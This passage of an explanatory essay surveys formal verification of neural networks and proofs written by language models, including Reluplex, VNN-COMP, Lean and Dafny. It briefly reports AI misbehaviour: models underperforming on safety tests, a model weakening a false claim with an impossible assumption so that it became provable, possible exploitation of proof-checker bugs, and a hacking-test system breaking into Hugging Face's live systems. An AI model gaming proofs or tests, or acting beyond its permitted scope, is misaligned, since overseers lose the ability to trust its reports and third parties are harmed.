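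O'Brien and colleagues add that companies that have to meet regulatory standards may gain from understating what their models can do, though some companies have studied the problem themselves. They also conclude that research on dangerous abilities is underfunded relative to the risk. Most of their respondents were invited because they worked in the listed areas, and may therefore have been inclined to favor more funding for their own subjects.

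The bridge comparison supports Kohli less than it first appears to. Bridge designers treat keeping the bridge standing as central to their job, but governments still write building codes and send independent inspectors, so a problem can be central to design and still need separate effort. A bridge also carries the same load whether or not an inspector is present, whereas an AI model may do worse in safety tests than it could. The survey's respondents ranked uncovering hidden abilities in AI models, including this kind of underperformance, sixth in priority among the 76 areas.

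## Proving properties of neural networks

In March 2019, Pushmeet Kohli's team at DeepMind took up the call for verified AI in the agendas of 2015 and 2016. In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), they proposed that developers search for the inputs on which a network does worst, train the network to handle them, and then prove that no such inputs remain.

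The team worked mainly on image classifiers. Nobody can define a sloth in terms of pixels, so researchers usually try to prove a more modest property called *local robustness*. It says that small changes to a given picture x never change its label:

for every picture x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε, label(x′) = label(x).

Classifiers violate this property easily, as the panda mistaken for a gibbon showed. In DeepMind's example, changing each pixel by at most two of its 255 brightness steps switched the label from sloth to race car.

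Meanwhile, researchers at Stanford University had begun to prove properties of networks used to advise aircraft on how to avoid one another. Engineers could write down much of what a network should do for that task.

### Searching for the worst case

Adversarial training, which Qin described in outline, has a compact formula. The training program looks for the parameters θ that achieve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

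Here x is a training picture, y is its correct label and δ is a disturbance. The loss L rises as the network gives the correct label a lower probability. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the disturbance within the limit ε that raises the loss most, and in the outer minimum, the developer chooses parameters that minimize the resulting loss.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the program approximates it. It calculates the *gradient*, which gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss, takes a small step in that direction, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. This finds one permitted disturbance, but the search may have missed a much worse one.

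Kohli's team and other researchers found that many models that seemed robust against weak attacks got essentially nothing right against stronger ones. A defence can make bad inputs harder to find without removing them. Suppose a developer rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16 before the network processes it. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded picture the same, so the gradient is zero and the attack program has no direction to follow. But a change of eight steps can push almost any pixel across a rounding boundary, and an attacker can work out which pixels to push by calculating the gradient for the same network without the rounding.

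Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, and a better attack can lower that limit. Searching for failures is still worthwhile. DeepMind's team also tested agents that navigate simulated mazes and, on average, perform as well as people. A deliberate search found surprisingly simple mazes in which the agents never reached the goal. Random sampling almost never produces such mazes. The team found failures in minutes that they would otherwise have taken days to uncover or might have missed.

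### Bounding every case at once

A proof has to cover every permitted disturbance, and there are far too many to try one by one. *Interval bound propagation* instead calculates a range for each value the network computes. It starts with the range each pixel can take and works forward layer by layer. If a layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix W and adds b, then inputs with midpoints c and half-widths r produce outputs with midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| is W without its minus signs. Many networks then apply a *ReLU*, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Interval bound propagation applies the ReLU to both ends of each range. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is still above the highest possible score for every other label, no permitted disturbance can change the answer.

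This is fast, but the ranges are often too wide. Take a tiny network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Each term can be anything from 0 to 1, so the interval calculation gives y a range of 0 to 2. In fact, y never exceeds 1, because whenever one term is positive the other is zero. The calculation treats the two terms separately, so it cannot prove even that y is at most 1.5.

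Splitting the problem at x = 0 solves it. When x is between 0 and 1, the second term is zero and y is at most 1. When x is between −1 and 0, the first term is zero and y is again at most 1. These two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

A verification method is *sound* if it never certifies a false property. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every property with either a proof or a counterexample. Intervals alone are sound but incomplete, because they can fail to prove a true property. Splitting every ReLU at zero and solving the resulting linear problem exactly in each case gives a complete method.

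The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Suppose a network passes each of its n inputs through a separate copy of the unit above and adds up the results. The total never exceeds n, but intervals give a limit of 2n, and each input that the program splits lowers that limit by only 1. To prove the true limit of n, the program has to split all n inputs. Each split doubles the number of cases, so the proof requires 2ⁿ of them. With 10 inputs that is 1,024 cases, and with 300 it is a number with 91 digits.

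Units that do not interact can be checked one at a time, but in a real network each layer mixes the outputs of the one before. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

Better bounds can make many of the splits unnecessary. A program can bound each ReLU with a sloping line instead of a fixed number. For x between −1 and 1,

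ReLU(x) ≤ (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

When the program adds the two lines, x cancels out, leaving the exact answer, y ≤ 1, without any splitting. The same calculation gives a limit of n for the network with n units. The best current verifiers use such lines and split only where the lines are too loose.

Developers can also train a network to make its properties easier to prove. Interval bounds are usually too loose to prove much about an ordinary network, but Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that using the bounds in training can make them tight. Their method replaces the inner maximum, the worst loss, with an upper bound calculated from intervals. Lowering this bound also limits the true worst loss, whereas adversarial training lowers only an underestimate of it. The simple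 method did better than more sophisticated ones on three standard image datasets.

*Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted disturbance changes the label. A classifier's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack.

### Collision avoidance, where engineers could write the rules

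ACAS Xu is a system that tells unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its designers computed the advice for a vast number of situations by solving an optimisation problem, and stored the results in a table. The table took up more than two gigabytes, which worried people who had to fit it into certified aircraft electronics. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks, which together need less than three megabytes, to reproduce it.

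The networks had a specification because they took only a few inputs, each with a physical meaning, and because the table already gave the advice they were supposed to copy. The engineers who designed the collision avoidance software wrote the properties themselves, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025).

Each network receives five numbers: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle θ at which the intruder lies, the intruder's heading ψ relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. It chooses among the 45 networks based on its previous advice and the time left until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated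 in height.

One property says that if an intruder is straight ahead and coming towards the aircraft, the network will not advise "clear of conflict". In symbols, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second:

if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,
then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

A heading of about 3.14 means that the aircraft are flying in opposite directions.

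Earlier certification work had relied partly on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still fail between the simulated points. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, searches the whole permitted region for a violation. It writes the network as a set of linear equations, then adds the limits on the inputs and the opposite of the property, which is that "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. It then uses the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear constraints, to look for numbers that satisfy all of these conditions at once.

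ReLUs are not linear, so simplex alone cannot handle them. Reluplex treats the number entering each ReLU and the number leaving it as separate variables and temporarily allows them not to match. It then repairs the mismatches one by one. It splits the problem into two cases only after repairing the same ReLU five times. In one case the ReLU passes its input through, and in the other it outputs zero. If Reluplex finds values that satisfy all the constraints, they are a counterexample. If every case ends in a contradiction, the property holds.

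The head-on property held on all 42 networks to which it applied. The proofs took about eight hours in total and an average of 1,240 splits per network, a tiny fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ cases theoretically possible with 300 ReLUs. Often, once Reluplex had split about a tenth of the ReLUs, the tighter bounds determined whether each of the others was active or inactive. On eight simple test properties with a four-hour limit, the best of five general-purpose solvers settled three, while Reluplex settled all eight, each within 93 seconds.

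Two of the failures were also informative. Reluplex found an input for which one network's advice differed from the table's. Similar discrepancies had turned up in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property said that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. It was false for 35 networks because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, which the developers decided was acceptable. Here verification had exposed a badly chosen requirement, which is normally the job of validation.

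### From the network to the aircraft

A network could satisfy the head-on property and still cause a collision if its earlier advice was bad. Even at the lowest speeds the property covers, the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second, so if they are at the same height they will meet in less than a second. An aircraft making a strong turn, at 3 degrees per second, would move sideways by about 22 feet in that time. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to show that following the networks' advice prevents collisions.

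Such a proof has to cover a loop, because each piece of advice changes the aircraft's path and therefore the network's next inputs. Sasaki (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of problem. VNN-COMP, an annual verification competition, mostly covers what a network does with a single input, while a complementary competition covers how a system containing a network behaves over time.

Researchers can sometimes build the physics into the network they check. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe 12 control problems in which each network includes equations of motion, safety limits and a controller. The best program settled all 12. However, the problems involve only two to six variables, and the proofs still depend on the equations and sensor readings being right.

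Rounding makes even the proof about the network less certain. Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, but computers round them. Cordeiro and colleagues warn that the network in the proof may therefore differ from the one in use. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic inside Reluplex for speed and acknowledged that they could not fully guarantee Reluplex's soundness. At the 2025 competition, the organisers found inputs that violated a property on one computer but not on another.

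Aviation authorities have to decide how much of this evidence to accept. Cofer (2023), an engineer at the aerospace company Collins, explains in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* why the usual rules for aircraft software do not help. Developers normally trace their code to requirements and measure how much of the code their tests exercise. But no single weight in a network corresponds to a requirement, and a few tests can exercise the entire network without revealing anything about its unintended behaviour.

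By 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency had published early guidance for comment, and a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE was drafting a standard, AS6983. The draft process requires developers to show that training has not introduced unintended behaviour. Cofer thought developers could make progress on software whose failure would have only minor consequences, and on small networks that read a few sensor values. He thought these small networks might qualify even for the most critical functions, but he did not expect networks that interpret camera images to meet the requirements yet.

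An example from Cofer's own work suggests that the demand is reasonable. He and his colleagues analysed a collision avoidance network from Boeing. It always turned away from an intruder that was dangerously close and flying in the same direction, but it did not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance.

Practical experience with formal proofs is still scarce. In *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa reviewed 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 and found limited real-world validation and persistent difficulty with large models.

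### Progress since 2019

Verifiers have become far faster on the problems they were first built for. In 2017, Reluplex needed two days to prove one property of a single ACAS Xu network and ran out of time on others. At VNN-COMP 2025, three verifiers settled all 186 of the ACAS Xu problems, each within a 116-second limit. Faster computers explain part of the improvement, though one of the three verifiers did not use a graphics processor.

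The winner in both 2025 and 2026 was α,β-CROWN, which combines sloping bounds with splitting. Its 2025 results varied greatly from one kind of network to another:

| Networks | Parameters in each | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
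| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the largest of the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled all the VGG16 problems. Some of these allowed only a single pixel to change, whereas the people who proposed the transformer problems had removed the easy ones. Transformers also multiply computed quantities by one another, which is harder to bound than a ReLU.

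Language models are also transformers, but much larger ones. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists VGG16 as the largest network in the latest competition, in a problem set from 2022. Some language models that anyone can download have about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and 13 million times as many as the vision transformers. Faster computers alone will not make it possible to verify models that large.

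Progress on robust accuracy has been slower. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests image classifiers against a standard set of strong attacks. One of its main tests uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and lets the attacks change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The best classifier from 2019 labelled about 60% of the photographs correctly under attack, and the best from 2024 labelled about 74% correctly. Without an attack, the 2024 classifier labelled about 94% correctly.

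Certified accuracy is lower still. With the same limit on disturbances, the best published figure in 2022 was about 40%, for a classifier that got little more than half of undisturbed photographs right. Developers had to give up a lot of ordinary accuracy to get a network they could prove properties of. The vision transformers in the table also get only 60% to 62% of undisturbed CIFAR-10 photographs right, partly because their designers made them very small.

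Verifiers contain mistakes. VNN-COMP 2025 included 50 problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, so every property in the set was false. NeuralSAT reported proofs of 12 of these properties, and CORA reported proofs of 18. NNV reported proofs of 190 of the 200 properties of the classifiers that distinguish 100 kinds of object. But α,β-CROWN had found counterexamples to 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's reported proofs conflict with counterexamples. NNV includes a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflict.

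The organisers subtract 150 points for a wrong answer and award only 10 for a right one. In the longer term, they would like verifiers to produce proofs that another program can check. Such proofs matter more now that AI can write competitive verifiers. Ladner and colleagues report that second place in 2026 went to Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Kohli's team had hoped in 2019 that AI would help people verify AI, and it now does in the limited sense that it can write verifiers. Users still have to trust that the verifier is sound, and a good competition result is weaker evidence of that than a proof someone else can check.

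### Were small disturbances the right thing to prove?

Local robustness is a practical specification because it is precise, requires no expert knowledge of the subject, and lets researchers compare methods on any image dataset. It also suits some security problems, since an attacker may be able to alter an input slightly without anyone noticing. Kohli and colleagues called small perturbations an "excellent testbed", but wanted researchers to move on to properties that matter more directly in practice.

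Robustness has little to do with whether an answer is right, since a classifier that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly robust. Certified accuracy partly addresses this by counting only correct labels, but it covers only labelled pictures and their immediate neighbours. A developer would prefer a guarantee for every realistic picture. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that realistic inputs usually have no precise mathematical definition, so researchers use small regions around known examples instead.

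Many ordinary changes fall outside those regions. If the sun comes out and a scene becomes 10% brighter, a person would hardly notice, but a pixel with a value of 200 rises to 220. That change of 20 steps is well beyond the usual limit of 8.

Some researchers have tried to describe more realistic changes. One set of problems in the 2025 competition concerns a camera that moves slightly inside a room, and one program settled all 100 of them. But the movements were on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree, far smaller than the shaking of a robot's camera.

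The sentence classifiers in the table perform tasks such as recognising when someone asks whether they are talking to a robot. A large language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small classifier then sorts the lists. To represent harmless rewording, the researchers generated variants of a sentence and drew a box around the resulting lists. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 647 of 1,080 boxes. However, a point in a box may not correspond to any sentence a person could write, and an unusual rewording may fall outside the box. The proofs also leave out the language model that produced the numbers, which is by far the largest part of the system.

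Properties that come from knowledge of the task look more promising. Collins Aerospace submitted networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last, and asked, among other things, whether the estimate moves in the right direction when the sensor readings change. Six of the seven programs settled all 62 problems. Until recently, the competition's standard language could not easily express comparisons between two runs of the same network. A new version that Ladner and colleagues describe can do so, and the 2026 competition already included problems that required it.

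A hospital could ask for proof of a similar property, for example that a sepsis score never falls when a patient's blood pressure becomes more dangerous. That would be more useful than a proof that tiny changes in blood pressure barely affect the score. But neither proof would have revealed that Epic's first model relied partly on antibiotics that doctors had already ordered.

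## Proofs written by language models, in mathematics and software

Nobody can yet verify a large language model the way engineers verified the ACAS Xu networks. But a language model can write a proof of a theorem or of a property of a piece of software, and a much smaller program can check that proof. By late 2026, language models had written proofs on a scale that no team of human experts could have managed.

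### How a proof checker works

A proof checker tests every step of a formal proof against fixed rules of logic. Lean and Rocq, two widely used checkers, are older than today's language models. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) recounts how Georges Gonthier used Rocq in 2005 to check the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. His proof was about 60,000 lines long.

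Take the much simpler claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. The author first defines "even": a number a is even if a = 2k for some whole number k. The author then states the theorem and supplies a proof. If a = 2m and b = 2n, then

a + b = 2m + 2n = 2(m + n).

The proof gives m + n as the required k and cites the distributive law. The checker looks up the law and confirms that it applies to these expressions and that the result fits the definition. If the author gives m × n instead, or cites a law that doesn't exist, the checker rejects the proof.

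Authors seldom write out every step of a proof. They use commands that search for the steps, and a small core program called the *kernel* checks whatever the search produces. The kernel applies the same checks regardless of who or what found the steps. The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) wrote of language models in *Prediction* that "it doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

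Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and a proof needs 1,000 steps. Without a checker, its chance of getting them all right is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 23,000. If a checker tests each step and the model retries the ones that fail, the model needs about 1,010 attempts in total. Even a model that is right 10% of the time would finish after about 10,000 attempts. The model's mistakes use time and computing power, but they don't make the finished proof less reliable.

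Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote, in 11 days, the first complete computer-checked proof that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Several early attempts failed because the AI agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic reports that about 7% of the substantive lines in the final proof still came from those attempts. The researchers could safely keep these lines because the checker had accepted them.

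Checks catch practically every failure here, so the highest acceptable failure rate in the earlier break-even formula is 1 − k/b, where *k* is the cost of an attempt with its check and *b* is the value of a success. If *k* is a hundredth of *b*, the model is worth using even if it fails 98 times in 100. Like AlphaFold, such a model is a counterexample to the strict reading.

People still have to trust several things. A mistake in the kernel could let a false theorem through, and the software researcher Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, notes that people discussing new Lean proofs now consider whether a language model has exploited such a mistake. Running other checkers on the same proof reduces this risk. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), six checkers have accepted Claude's 17.4-million-line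 proof of the Riemann hypothesis. An author can also leave a gap by assuming a step without proof. In Lean, as *The AI Architect* explains, the word "sorry" marks such steps, so a reader has to check that none remain. The hardest thing to check is whether the theorem and its definitions mean what people think they mean.

### What Lean settled about VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof by Claude of a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. The conjecture concerns two similar formulas for a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. For larger tables, both formulas multiply one number from each row and column, in every possible way, and add up the products, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*,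 works through the table with rows (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), which has a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450.

The minus signs in the determinant allow shortcuts. The determinant of a 20-by-20 table combines about 2.4 billion billion products, but a computer can find it in a few thousand steps. Valiant conjectured that programs that only add and multiply have no such shortcut for the permanent. VP is, roughly, the class of formulas that such programs can compute in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the table's size. VNP contains VP and also includes the permanent, and Claude proved that the two classes differ.

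*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the proof consists of a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean in 324 files. OpenAI released its own proof about four hours later, also with a formal version.

Lean verified that the conclusion follows from the definitions, so nobody has to read the 73,000 lines. People still have to read the final statement and the definitions it depends on. If the definition of a permitted program had accidentally left out multiplication, the theorem would have been true but easy to prove and worthless. A subtler mistake is possible because the paper claims its result for every *field*, meaning every number system that allows the usual arithmetic. In some fields 1 + 1 = 0, so adding and subtracting are the same and the permanent equals the determinant. A formal statement that used only the permanent would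 be false in those fields, and the proof needs a different formula for them.

Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files that accompanied OpenAI's mathematics papers, or roughly one in eight, did not state the theorem the paper claimed. The checker could not detect these mismatches because it never compares the file with the paper.

Checking a proof also doesn't show whether the result is new. The mathematician Terence Tao tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and 14 had already appeared in earlier papers. The A-Lab's researchers had similar trouble with their "new" materials. People also have to judge what a proof is useful for. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur thinks the VP ≠ VNP result goes far beyond mathematicians' earlier techniques, but that they still have to find out how widely its methods apply.

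### Turning tests into proofs for 123 libraries

Almost everyone accepts a cruder specification for ordinary software, that it shouldn't crash. Programmers check this partly by *fuzzing*. They write a small test program that passes a string of bytes to a software library, such as one that reads XML files, and run it on enormous numbers of automatically generated strings. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for many open-source libraries.

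Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem to turn such tests into proofs. Where a fuzzer tries some inputs, Claude had to prove a statement of this form:

for every input x smaller than 64 megabytes, the test program, when run on x, exits normally.

Claude proved that 239 test programs covering 123 libraries exit normally for every possible input, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A normal exit excludes crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not have covered them all.

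Attempting a proof can expose a bug. Suppose a program reads a length n from a file and copies n bytes into a space with room for 256. A proof that it never writes outside that space must show that n is at most 256 whenever copying begins. This is easy if the program always checks n first. If one route through the code lacks the check, the proof fails on that route. A fuzzer finds the same bug only if one of its inputs takes that route with n above 256.

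The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a memory overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML. These finds are valuable even if one doubts the proofs, because a programmer can confirm a bug by running the program and watching it fail.

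The proofs concern compiled machine code, not the source code that programmers write. Nobody therefore has to trust the compiler, which translates source code into machine code and may contain bugs. The researchers instead had to describe mathematically what each instruction does on a RISC-V processor and how the Linux operating system treats a running program. The guarantee holds only as far as that description is accurate. It does not cover errors that arise when several parts of a program run at once, libraries that a program loads while running, or faulty hardware.

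Most servers and laptops do not use RISC-V processors, so they run different machine code from the code in the proofs. A week after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) described a similar proof for one program on x86, a much more common design that is harder to describe mathematically. The guarantee for the 123 libraries also covers only the functions that the test programs call, and only as those programs call them. Another application may use the same library differently.

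### The comparison with seL4

The best-known earlier proof about working software concerns seL4, a *microkernel* (the small central part of an operating system). The proof shows that about 8,700 lines of C code do exactly what their specification requires. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

| | seL4 | The OSS-Fuzz libraries |
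|---|---|---|
| Property proved | The code meets a full specification of its behaviour | 239 test programs exit normally |
| Inputs covered | All | Those under 64 megabytes |
| Code in the proof | 8,700 lines of C | Compiled code from 123 libraries |
| Length of proof | 200,000 lines | About 180 million lines |
| Author of the proof | People | Claude, under researchers' direction |

Claude's proofs are about 900 times as long, but length is a poor measure of achievement. A binary of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction, and nobody had much reason to shorten the proofs. The saving in human work is more impressive. Anthropic's post lists 15 authors, and even if each had spent a full year on the project, that would be about six weeks of human work per library, not counting the cost of computing.

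The seL4 team proved a much stronger property than the library project did. A library that read every XML file as blank would still be crash-free, whereas a microkernel that never crashed but gave one program access to another's memory would violate seL4's specification. Much of the seL4 team's effort also went into deciding what the kernel should do. The library project largely avoided that work by choosing a property that needs little discussion.

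In two smaller parts of Anthropic's project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the format's published definition, and wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python that it proved matches a formal description of how Python behaves. The proof could not rule out errors in that description, so the researchers tested it by running more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the roughly 850 disagreements were all in known edge cases.

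### Proofs of very little

In the library project, people had already written the tests, so Claude had limited freedom to choose what to prove. But developers who ask a model for new software often let it write the specification too. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) shows that the resulting proofs may establish little.

Vempaty and colleagues worked with Dafny, a programming language with an automatic verifier. A Dafny program can include a *postcondition*, a statement about its result that the verifier must prove. They distinguish three problems. The verifier may reject the program. It may accept a program whose postcondition never refers to the specification. Or the postcondition may refer to a specification that doesn't capture what the user wanted.

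Their example is a program that should return the largest number in a list. Suppose the model writes a specification called "MaxCorrect", which requires only that the result r be at least zero, and then writes a program that always returns 0. Given the list 5, 3, 7, the program returns 0. Since 0 ≥ 0, the verifier accepts it. A proper specification has two requirements:

r is in the list, and r ≥ x for every x in the list.

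Without the first requirement, a program could return a number larger than any in the list, and without the second, it could return whichever number comes first.

To see how common these problems are, the researchers reproduced an earlier system for writing verified programs, using Claude Opus 4.7, and ran it on three collections of short programming tasks.

| Tasks | Programs the verifier accepted | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs whose postcondition refers to the specification |
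|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,625 of 1,640 (99.1%) | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,217 of 2,280 (97.2%) | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 9,731 of 10,550 (92.2%) | 10.6% | 2.3% |

For about 95% of the accepted HumanEval programs, Dafny had proved only basic facts, such as that the program eventually stops, and nothing general about whether the answer was right. The evidence that most of the programs were right came instead from the standard tests, which about 93% passed.

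The gap between 99.1% and 1.9% is best read as a warning about what "99.1% verified" can mean, not as a count of vacuous proofs. A postcondition can be meaningful without referring to a separate specification, for example by stating directly that the result is twice the input, and the researchers themselves say that a missing reference does not make a proof vacuous. The earlier system's instructions also contained an example without a postcondition, and the model copied its form.

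Their second experiment is more worrying because it used their own system, which requires every proof to refer to a specification. On two sets of tasks, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) still failed hidden tests. Some of these failures may come from translating the programs into another language or from mistakes in the tests. But of the 1,316 programs in the second set that passed, only 535 (41%) also passed checks that included whether the postcondition accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. In many of the other cases, the program was probably right and its specification faulty. Such a proof gives poor protection later, since someone could introduce a bug and the program could still pass verification.

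These were short exercises written by a single model that Anthropic has since replaced with better ones. A newer model might well write better specifications, but the verifier would not show whether they were better.

### Replies from practitioners

People who verify software for a living largely agree that the difficulty has moved from proofs to specifications. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) responds to the head of Anthropic's coding tool, who had asked Claude to describe some software in Lean and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, accept that the bugs were real but object to treating the exercise as a proof that the software is correct, since Claude may have described it wrongly.

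In one test, researchers asked Claude for a formal description of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several computers. Claude essentially reproduced a description from the academic paper on the method Etcd uses. This description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's actual code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the software.

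Tolmach and Klaus also give a mathematical example. If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² is 9 × 5, or 45. Researchers gave a model the false claim that 3ˣ⁺² is 51 and asked it to restate the claim formally. The model added the assumption that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and any statement can be proved from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken a statement instead of finding the bug.

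For software, they recommend translating code into its mathematical description with a fixed, tested program instead of a language model. If someone finds a mistake in a translation rule, correcting the rule repairs every translation that used it. The library project's work on compiled code applies the same principle by using one description of the processor for every program.

Keles wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". He says he trusts a bug report more than a claim of verification, because anyone can understand and reproduce a bug, while one bad definition can undermine a claim about every possible input. In the past, he argues, readers could assume that a famous verified system had a serious specification, because experts had staked their reputations on it and others had built on their work. Even those systems had bugs.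 By his rough guess, AI has multiplied the amount of "verified" software a thousandfold, and reviewers cannot give each new proof the same attention.

His point about naming properties is sound, and compression software illustrates it. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, a compression program whose developers proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. This guarantee is important, but a program that leaves every file unchanged would also satisfy it. Even a good property covers only the part of the system included in the proof. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a memory overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that runs Lean programs, including a verified implementation of zlib.

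### The software beneath AI systems

An AI model runs on ordinary chips and software, which are much easier to specify than the model itself. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) describes a study of whether formal methods could meaningfully secure this infrastructure. Earlier work gives some reason for optimism about particular layers, since the seL4 team verified a kernel and the CompCert project verified a realistic compiler. But each project took experts years, and a data centre uses far more code than either the kernel or the compiler contains.

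The research institute RAND is paying for a test of whether AI can speed this up. Galois' *High Voltage* describes the project, in which the research company Galois and the firm Math, Inc. try to prove that about 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel's WireGuard code follow the published protocol and have no memory errors. WireGuard encrypts network traffic, and these lines cover the "handshake", in which two computers agree on secret keys. This is a good test because the code is already widely used and the specification comes from the protocol rather than from a model.

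The RAND report *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* suggests building some inference data centres (which run finished models for users) with only the features they need, so that there is less to verify, and using formal methods for the components that most need assurance. RAND's researchers think operators could start now with proven technology. Because such centres would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, the researchers recommend them for uses such as national security and emergency response rather than for general business.

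Verified infrastructure could make a model harder to steal or tamper with, but it would not improve the model's answers. Epic's first sepsis model, for example, would have missed the same patients on a perfectly verified computer.

### Checking the product without verifying the producer

When Lean accepts Claude's proof of VP ≠ VNP, people have verified a *product*, one particular output, but have learned almost nothing about Claude. Verifying the *producer* would mean proving that the model behaves acceptably across all the requests and situations it may encounter. Network verifiers such as α,β-CROWN prove properties of producers, but only for networks far smaller than a language model. Galois' *Formal methods + AI* said some years ago that most machine-learning models "simply do not lend themselves to formal verification".

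Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* describes two events from the summer of 2026. In one, an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems and supplied proofs that anyone could download and check within minutes. In the other, a system using OpenAI's models in a test of hacking ability found a security loophole and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI linked the incident to its own testing. A proof checker would not have helped in the second case, because the harm came from what the system did and not from a document it submitted for approval.

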